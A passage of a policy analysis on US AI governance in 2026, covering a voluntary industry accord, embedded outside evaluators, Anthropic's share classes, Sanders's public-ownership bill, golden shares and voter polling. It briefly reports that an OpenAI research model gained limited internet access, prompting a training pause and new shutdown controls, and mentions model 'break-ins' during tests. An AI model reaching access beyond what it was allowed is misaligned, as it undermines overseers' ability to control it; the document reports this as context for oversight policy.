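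In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which talks the government would not challenge. Customers could still sue, because the Sherman Act lets private parties bring their own cases, and only Congress could reliably protect the companies from those suits.

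### Self-restraint in place of law

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord asks the companies for four kinds of checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

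The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Amodei called it "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to convince the public that the technology works as intended, and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and did not sign, treated the accord as proof that companies were already taking responsibility, which, if true, gives Congress less reason to act.

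Zuckerberg had good reason to stay on friendly terms with President Trump. After Zuckerberg suspended him from Facebook in 2021, Trump called Zuckerberg a criminal and threatened him with life imprisonment. Fortune (2026) contrasts Zuckerberg's later efforts to win Trump over with Anthropic's refusal to follow the same "playbook".

OpenAI signed during a pause that ran from 20 September to 1 October. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then changed its procedures, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write and review a case that a model is safe before the model moves from research to internal use and then to release. In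 August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

The September pause only partly meets Sacks's dare, because OpenAI was responding to an accident and stopped for 11 days. The company also kept its commercial plans, and on 29 September OpenAI presented a personal assistant and other new products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The pause does show that a leading company can stop its most advanced work at short notice, which weakens the argument that competition makes stopping impossible, though OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart.

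Outside evaluators give the public a better chance of learning what happens inside AI companies. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its employees. It compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI made a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

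METR has less secure access and less power than the bank examiners it is compared with. A bank can't end its examiners' access when they become inconvenient, and the regulator that employs them can punish the bank. METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a model. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan in September that this kind of auditing would be "company-controlled" until companies settled and published their commitments. The companies have since published some of the terms but could still withdraw, which is a good reason to require the arrangement by law, as Amodei proposes.

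### The November quarrel

In late November the executives also argued about whether humans should ever give up control of decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both called for keeping humans in charge, but did not name Anthropic.

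Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

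Amodei's distinction works for driving but is harder to apply to a system that decides who gets a welfare payment, because that decision is both a task and a part of government. His June essay dealt with another such case, fully autonomous weapons. He wanted courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee them, perhaps by giving a legal review panel control of an off switch, and he wanted to ban their use inside the United States. Given those views, he does not seem eager to let AI rule, although some of his employees may be.

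Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had taken a similar position to Altman and Wang's in October. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he argued companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or turn against them, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. A month earlier, Microsoft had drafted a code of conduct that ranks human control above a model's capability. But the human in charge could be a Microsoft manager, so a company could follow this principle without giving the public any say.

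### Testing the executives' motives

Many outsiders think the companies want to shape the rules before others do. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety measures. The timing supports this view, because the slowdown statements came nine days after Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence and less than two months before the midterms. Berkowitz suggested putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

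An executive can fear AI and also want to write the rules for it. No one can distinguish these motives by listening to speeches, but executives' responses to real proposals give some evidence, especially when a rule would cost their company money.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety bill SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it |
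| Own proposal for federal rules, June 2026 | Government could block a release | Evaluator could not block a release |
| Trump's order on voluntary review, June 2026 | Welcomed it and asked for binding rules | Submitted its latest model and limited the release under pressure |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed, and called it "a start" | Signed |

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down.

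Anthropic's record fits sincere concern fairly well. Its June framework opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strict as the company's own strongest proposals. A company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would welcome a weak federal law that overrode the states. Anthropic's thresholds would also exempt small competitors, whereas large companies sometimes seek rules that small competitors can't afford. Anthropic also lost business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, though that dispute was about how the government could use its models, not about government safety rules.

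Anthropic's warnings to investors are weaker evidence of sincerity. In its leaked share prospectus, the company said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, so a cynical company might have included much the same warning.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. It opposed the California bill and left the power to block releases out of its own plan, which suggests that it wanted to keep the final decision. Basu reports that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, The New York Times revealed that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models' first break-ins. Delaying its share sale may have been less of a sacrifice than it appears, because the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private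 investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The two pauses and the evaluators are better evidence that its behaviour changed after the accidents.

Musk has supported AI regulation more consistently than he has slowed his own AI development. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and four months later he announced xAI. He also backed SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI, while Google and Meta opposed it. In late June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to join the voluntary review. Meta did sign the accord, which is not legally enforceable.

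The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September would have demanded the most from AI executives. The bill would begin by stopping development, which Amodei and Altman both ruled out, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The two executives could have refused because they sincerely feared that China would overtake a paused America or because they were protecting a trillion-dollar company, so their refusal is weak evidence of their motives.

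## Would a public stake give the public control?

Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, partly so that it can block harmful decisions. Whether the shares would give the public that power depends on the rights that come with them and on how much the government would lose by using those rights.

### Profits and votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits, through dividends or a higher sale price. The owner can also vote on who sits on the board and on big changes such as a merger. Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model. The directors they elect choose the chief executive, whose staff build and release models.

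Companies can issue shares that carry only a vote or only a claim on profits. An investor with non-voting shares can make money but can't remove a chief executive. Votes also affect how much cash the claim on profits produces, because the board decides whether to pay dividends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up Anthropic's policy as "There Will Be No Dividends." Under that policy, a public fund that held Anthropic shares would have to sell some of them to get cash to distribute.

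### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic separated profits from votes almost completely when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes of stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the situation after the November sale.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
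|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| E | Employees | No | Only on certain protections |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

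The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most other matters that go to shareholders. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no say in this vote. The company warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

The trust is a group of up to five people who choose their own successors. Anthropic says they own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits, so they would lose nothing by putting safety first. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees could together overrule them.

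A public fund that held half of the Class A shares would have about 25% of the general vote (half of Class A's 49.9%) and no part in choosing the trust's four directors. The founders could outvote it even if every other Class A shareholder sided with it.

The fund would have more influence if the founders disagreed or left. If most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. A fund with half of those shares would need only a few allies to win. The special share also disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. The fund would then hold half of the general vote, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

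A large stake can therefore come with very little power. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, in non-voting shares. OpenAI discussed giving the government the same percentage. If those shares also carried no votes, the public would get money but no control.

### What Sanders's bill would change

Sanders's bill would give the public fund half of every class of shares, not just Class A. Read literally, it would make Anthropic issue a second founders' share and a second trust share, both for the government. Two founders' shares can't each carry 50.1% of the general vote, so the fund and the founders would presumably split that 50.1%. Together with its half of the Class A votes, this would give the fund half of the general vote.

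The fund would probably win the three seats that the general vote decides, since many small shareholders don't vote. But the fund and the trust would hold one share each in the election of the other four directors, and neither could elect anyone without the other's vote. Directors usually stay until someone replaces them, so the trust's four might remain. At a company with only one class of share, a fund with half the votes could often elect the whole board.

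Sanders first promised the public equal representation on company boards, but the U.S. Senate text ties the number of public directors to the fund's votes. Guaranteeing half the seats would give the public the same position at every company, whatever the founders had written into its charter.

With half the board seats, public directors could block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a merger or a sale of new shares. They could use that power to bargain over safety. But managers can usually release a model without asking the board, and a tied board could not order them to stop or dismiss the chief executive. Equal representation would work better if the law also required the public directors' consent for certain decisions, including releases.

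*First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, goes further. The public would appoint or elect a bare majority of directors at frontier companies, and shareholders would have no part in choosing those directors. El-Sayed also wants public ownership, but under his board rule a government could have a majority on the board without owning any shares.

Sanders's bill also bars the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in a way that coordinates how they compete, even unintentionally. If the commission told both OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models, the companies could argue that it had broken this rule. But delaying only one company's model would mostly help the other company. American Action Forum raises the opposite worry, that nobody could enforce the rule because the public directors at every company would be pursuing the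 same goals. The bill doesn't make clear whether the commission could slow the whole industry, which is what many people who worry about safety want most.

### A regulator with shares to protect

Even if the government had enough votes to stop a company, it might not want to. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's goals but argue that ownership would give the government incentives that work against those goals. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia shares would double in value too. They expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do, and the government to loosen rules, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition. They suspect AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect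 favourable policies to be worth more than the shares they give up.

Huddleston and DeHaven make a similar argument from the libertarian side. They think a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns, and that officials might favour that company when they buy software.

The payments in Sanders's bill show how strong this temptation could be. The yearly payout depends on the fund's market value. If a new safety rule cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the payment to each American would fall from about $1,030 to about $926. Any politician who supported the rule would have to defend cutting everyone's payment by roughly $100 a year.

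Reason predicts the opposite problem, that the companies will do badly and the fund will fail because the bill lets public directors put workers, safety and the environment ahead of profit. Both predictions could be partly right, since they concern different people. The bill protects directors who sacrifice profit, but not members of Congress facing voters who want their payments. The conflict of interest would therefore be most serious in Congress, which writes the rules for the whole industry.

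The government already has a smaller interest of this kind, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather share the wealth from AI through taxes, for example on the energy that data centres use. Taxes would weaken the conflict, because households would not receive payments that rose and fell with AI companies' share prices. But some conflict would remain, because a government that came to rely on an energy tax would lose money whenever data centres used less energy.

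### Publicly built AI

Sanders and Schneier propose a "public option" to influence how AI develops. Public institutions would build and run their own models, and private companies would have to match or beat them to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and public researchers built on public supercomputers, using appropriately licensed data. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best American models on performance, but consider it far better on transparency and compliance with European copyright rules.

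A public model could give a school or a government office an alternative if it disliked a company's terms. It couldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or help a worker whose employer prefers the private one. It would also have to be good enough for customers to switch, and building such a model would be expensive. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in a single year, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is more than a third of the roughly $200 billion that Congress spends each year on all research and development.

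In August the same two authors suggested a cheaper way to get frontier models. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the companies might never make a steady profit, because models lose their value within months and Chinese and open-source developers give away similar ones. It proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and run their research like the national laboratories and their data centres like local water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

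This fits their objection to Sanders's fund. An agency with no private shareholders has no share price to protect, so its managers could accept lower revenue in return for safety. Researchers might leave over the pay, though fewer companies would be able to hire them if the industry had collapsed. The bigger difficulty is that the government would have to wait for a crash. Investors were still buying Anthropic's shares in November, when the company and some of its shareholders raised nearly $120 billion and the shares rose above their offer price. The plan offers the public no control over AI companies while they are successful, which is when their models are likely to matter most.

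### Intel

The government's stake in Intel is the closest existing case to a minority stake in an AI company. The government agreed to be a passive owner and gave up some power to get the shares. According to Intel, the deal cancelled conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let the government reclaim money or share in profits. In return, the government gained one new form of leverage, the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. Giving up majority ownership of that business would therefore be costly for Intel's other shareholders.

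Court papers suggest that the government had plenty of influence over Intel before it owned any of the company's stock. In August 2025 a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to company notes quoted in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). Earlier that month Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The government was also holding $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, and it released them in exchange for the stock. An Intel shareholder is suing over the deal and says the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

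Intel's experience supports critics who say a government will promote a company it partly owns, since the commerce secretary later recommended Intel to potential customers. It is little evidence that shares bring control, because the pressure on Intel came from grants and the presidency. It also can't show what a government would do with half the votes, because the US government promised to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything.

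The government's Intel stake has been a good but volatile investment so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts its value at about $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion in early November. A public fund that held only AI shares might have to cut its payments just as sharply.

### Golden shares

The golden share in US Steel gave the government real control over one decision by letting it forbid the closure of the Granite City works. Because the share pays the government none of US Steel's profits, officials had no financial reason to avoid using the veto. Britain has kept a golden share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce since privatising it in 1987, mainly to prevent a foreign takeover, and has left the managers to run the business.

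These vetoes work because the government knew in advance which decisions it cared about, and because a closure or a foreign takeover is hard to hide. A golden share in an AI company could cover the release of a model or the sale of the company. But a veto over releases alone would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests. A veto also can't make a company do something new, such as spend more on safety research.

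Anthropic's trust holds a stake much like a golden share, but with the power to choose most of the board instead of vetoing particular decisions. A government that wanted control without a conflict of interest could ask for a similar share and leave the profits to investors.

### Norway and Alaska

The two funds that Sen. Bernie Sanders cites as models provide little evidence that a public fund can steer companies. Norway's fund invests only abroad, and its stake in the world's listed companies averages around 1.5%. It votes its shares but often loses. In November 2025 it opposed a Tesla pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but the other shareholders approved it.

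Nathan Sanders and Schneier use Norway as a warning, arguing that its sovereign wealth fund's stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, is a better test of that argument than the fund's small foreign holdings, because the state owns about two-thirds of Equinor directly and also regulates it. But Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%, so the state would have a strong interest in oil even if it sold every share.

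Alaska's experience is more useful as evidence about payments. The fund has collected oil money since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. Schena puts it at $91 billion, or about $123,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents, yet this year's dividend is $1,200. The fund also helps pay for the state's budget, so larger dividends leave less money for schools and roads. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per American and is supposed to pay a dividend almost as large as Alaska's, but Congress would face the same competing demands.

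Alaska's control over oil companies comes from its laws, taxes and ownership of much of the land they drill, not from the Alaska Permanent Fund.

### Votes, managers and regulators

The public's control would depend first on the voting rights attached to its stake. Shares like Anthropic's Class N are enough to share wealth, and they give politicians fewer chances to interfere. Stopping dangerous decisions requires votes or vetoes that cover those decisions, but not a claim on profits. Sanders's fund combines the two aims, which makes it harder to protect people's payments by investing in many industries, as Alaska's fund does. If Sanders's fund could sell AI shares to invest elsewhere, it would lose votes with every ordinary share it sold. A separate golden share would let it sell the rest and keep its veto.

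The people who manage the stake also need some independence from the president. Sanders's bill would give the commissioners five-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one until five years after they left, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules are sensible, but a president might ignore them. In 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a very similar rule meant to protect them.

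The last choice is who regulates the companies. The US Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. After critics complained that it went easy on the industry, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate commission. Sanders's two AI bills would together make a similar separation, because the September bill puts licensing in a new department and the June bill puts the shares in a commission within the Treasury. The department would have more direct control, since it could refuse a release without winning a vote on any board. But its secretary would sit in the president's cabinet, and Congress would both set its budget and decide how to spend the income from the shares.

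## What voters support

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, and large majorities in both parties support safety tests. It is much less clear whether they want the public to own AI companies, because their answers change with the wording of the question and the politician behind the plan.

### Half the stock for the public

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, as Sanders introduced his ownership bill in the Senate. It asked whether they supported making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public." A random half read that Sanders had proposed this, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found 69% support without Sanders's name and 64% with it.

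Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the plan when Sanders's name wasn't mentioned. Republican support fell to 48% when it was. The party figures look a little high, since three groups of equal size would average about 73%, not the overall 69%.

The five-point drop in overall support could be due to chance, because two groups of about 850 people can easily differ by that much. The 11-point drop among Republicans is probably real, but nearly half of them still backed the plan when they knew it came from Sanders.

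The 69% figure overstates how firmly people support the plan. Only 21% supported it strongly, while 48% supported it "somewhat". Verasight also didn't offer an unsure option, which a third or more of respondents chose when it was available on other questions in the same survey. People who had never thought about who should own AI companies had to pick a side, and a publicly owned fund sounds appealing. The question did not mention that the companies would get nothing for their shares, or that a government commission would vote those shares. But it also left out the yearly payments, which might have made the plan more popular.

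### A stake for the government

A month later the business channel CNBC asked voters about government ownership in general and found much less support. Opinion Today (2026), a newsletter that collects polls, reports that in CNBC's July All-America poll only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies, while 49% thought it was not and 32% were undecided. Even if all the undecided voters had been in favour, support would have reached only 51%, so they do not explain the difference from Verasight's result.

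The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two polls' results. A "fund owned by the American public" implies that respondents would be owners, while a stake held by "the federal government" implies that politicians would be. Both descriptions fit Sanders's bill, so its supporters and opponents can each describe it accurately and expect opposite reactions. CNBC also asked about companies in general, including many that voters don't object to. It asked whether ownership was appropriate, which is a question of principle, whereas Verasight asked about a plan. Because the questions differ in all these ways, the polls can't show which difference mattered most.

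Some voters support particular deals for government ownership of a company without accepting such ownership in general. RMG Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 25 and 26 August 2025, just after the government agreed to take its stake in Intel. Only 23% accepted government ownership of a private company in general, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). But 43% favoured the Intel deal and 38% opposed it, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025). At least a fifth of voters therefore favoured the deal without endorsing the general principle. When asking about Intel, RMG named Trump, called the company "financially troubled" and explained that the government would get 10% of the stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants. Voters may have liked getting something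 back for taxpayers' money, and some may have trusted Trump.

### Trump's stake and Sanders's stake

Another poll on the Intel deal suggests that support for public stakes may depend heavily on which politician is behind them. On 22 August 2025, the day Intel agreed to sell the stake, Plymouth Union Public Research surveyed 600 people online. It asked whether the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 62% said yes, including 83% of Republicans. Among Democrats, 51% were opposed, and independents split 52% to 48% in favour.

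Ten months later, Democrats were far more favourable than Republicans to Sanders's plan, reversing the earlier split. The reversal could reflect party loyalty or differences between the two policies. Party loyalty is the more obvious explanation, especially since Sanders himself had supported the government taking a stake in Intel. But the government was paying for its Intel shares, so a Republican who dislikes high taxes could support that stake and oppose Sanders's plan regardless of who proposed them.

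Verasight's experiment is better evidence of how sponsors affect support because it changed only the name. Adding Sanders's name reduced Republican support for the plan but did not turn most Republicans strongly against it. If Trump personally backed a public stake in AI companies, Republican support would probably rise. Democratic support might fall, as it seems to have done for the government's stake in Intel.

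Democrats may be less enthusiastic about public ownership of AI than of other industries. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) describes a September poll of Democratic voters, commissioned by an advocate of public ownership. Large majorities wanted public ownership and operation of healthcare and the electrical grid, and a slight majority wanted it for railways. For AI, the article reports only that supporters far outnumbered opponents. Public ownership and operation goes further than Sanders's half share, and many respondents may have had no opinion about a government running ChatGPT.

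### Tests, audits and blocking a release

Voters agree much more about weaker forms of control. Verasight asked about three safety rules in the same June survey. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about several more, having people learn about and deliberate on each proposal before answering. The program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers a national survey of 2,509 adults from 11 to 26 February, and surveys of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts from 27 May to 25 June. The Maryland figures in this table are national.

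| Proposal | Pollster | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | Verasight | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Independent evaluators must review those systems before release | Verasight | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Government may block a system "if it is found to pose a risk" | Verasight | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| A new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules | Program for Public Consultation | 80% | 85% | 79% |
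| A government test for new programs that make critical decisions | Program for Public Consultation | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | Program for Public Consultation | 74% | 77% | 73% |
| Half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, Sanders not named | Verasight | 69% | 82% | 59% |

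The parties are 23 points apart on the public fund and no more than six points apart on anything else in the table. Support also holds up in the competitive states and districts that decide elections. At least 66% of Republicans favoured the new agency in every one that the Maryland researchers surveyed. Audits were the least popular proposal, but at least 58% of people supported them in each place.

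This support seems to survive counterarguments. In an earlier national survey of 1,202 adults, from 30 July to 7 August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation found people receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals. That makes the support for regulation more convincing than the 69% support for the public fund, since Verasight gave people no arguments about the fund.

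Some of these questions are easy to say yes to, though, because few people would let a company release a system that someone has already "found to pose a risk". Real disputes are about whether the risk exists. Verasight came closer to such a dispute when it asked who should have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Only 49% chose the government, while 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Support for the government was nearly the same among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%). Among people who chose a side, about 77% picked the government, close to the 81% who would let it block a release. Support fell mainly because many people were unsure, so a campaign against such a power might still persuade them.

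The Maryland questions about tests and audits also concern software that decides insurance claims, loans and hiring. A voter who wants the government to check hiring software may not have thought about whether it should license the next Claude model.

Voters who want AI regulated do not always want the government to be in charge. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May. Asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest, including 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, and 19% chose promoting innovation. About three-quarters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for it to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government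 (51%).

The party gap also depends on the question here. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, according to its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). But in a Vanderbilt University poll released in March, Republicans favoured regulating AI slightly more than Democrats did, by 61% to 56%, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The Annenberg question may have divided the parties more because judging whether the government has done enough partly means judging Trump.

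### Slowing down

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, shortly after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

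Voters who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want to stop it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites an October CNBC poll in which about 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. Bannon and Kremer hope to win over these voters, most of whom seem to want something closer to licensing than to Sanders's ban.

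Support for international agreements is also less solid than the table suggests. The Maryland researchers asked about a treaty by itself, and 78% of Republicans favored it. Balara reports that when Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently, and six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate. Opponents of a treaty would propose acting independently in any real debate, so the Fox result is probably the better guide to how Republicans would react to a treaty.

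### Whom voters trust

Since Trump returned to office, Democrats have lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans have gained some. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a survey of US adults conducted on 17–23 February 2026 with one from 2024. The table shows the share of people with little or no confidence, counting those who lean towards a party as its supporters.

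| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| In companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Democrats distrust the government more than the companies, yet still want it to be able to block a release. These views can be consistent because Pew asked whether the government would regulate *effectively*. A Democrat who thinks Trump is too soft on AI companies would express little confidence in him and still want stricter rules. Democrats could also want the government to have the power now so that a future president can use it. Ownership is harder to support on those grounds, because the shares would give influence to whoever is president in the meantime.

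Republicans have also warmed to the companies themselves. The Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of America's best-known companies. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Anthropic's gap is only one point, despite its fight with the Trump administration, and it ranks 15th overall, while OpenAI ranks 68th. If this trend continues, the populist right will find it harder to turn its own voters against the industry.

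For now, most voters in both parties distrust Big Tech, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026). Only 9% of the people Verasight surveyed thought that AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, while export controls were keeping Fable 5 off the market. More people chose the government (30%) than Anthropic (14%), but 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

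Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of registered voters consider Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% say big government. The poll surveyed 1,002 voters from 12 to 15 June 2026. In 2019, 58% told Fox News that big government was the greater threat and 35% said Big Tech. In 2026, Republicans were evenly divided, but very conservative voters still feared the government more, by 11 points. A plan that puts the government on the boards of technology companies gives those voters reason to object to both the government's role and the companies'.

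Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling it. When asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said they could trust neither.

### Does AI move votes?

Very few voters consider AI the most important political issue. In a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts, 1% said AI should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1% of voters called AI the country's biggest issue and 3% called it the second biggest, while 46% ranked the cost of living first or second. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked an open-ended question about what people most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The economy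 led with 29% of registered voters, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the results.

AI was still a low priority for voters at the election. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" when the firm asked what had driven people's votes. Axios therefore greatly exaggerated when it claimed that AI was "up there with jobs, the economy, immigration and climate change" as an election issue. Senior congressional staff had been more accurate in April, when only 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the same voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

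Other polls make AI look much more important to voters. In the July Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll (2026), 53% of voters said they would be more likely to support candidates who favoured slowing AI development. But a question like that raises a single issue, and at an election the same voters also consider prices, healthcare, immigration and which party they usually support.

Data centres matter more to voters than AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that the share of Americans against a data centre in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while their broader views of AI stayed the same. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in exit polls on 3 November called data centres a major factor in their vote. This is compatible with Cygnal's 1%, because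 a voter can have several major factors but only one top factor.

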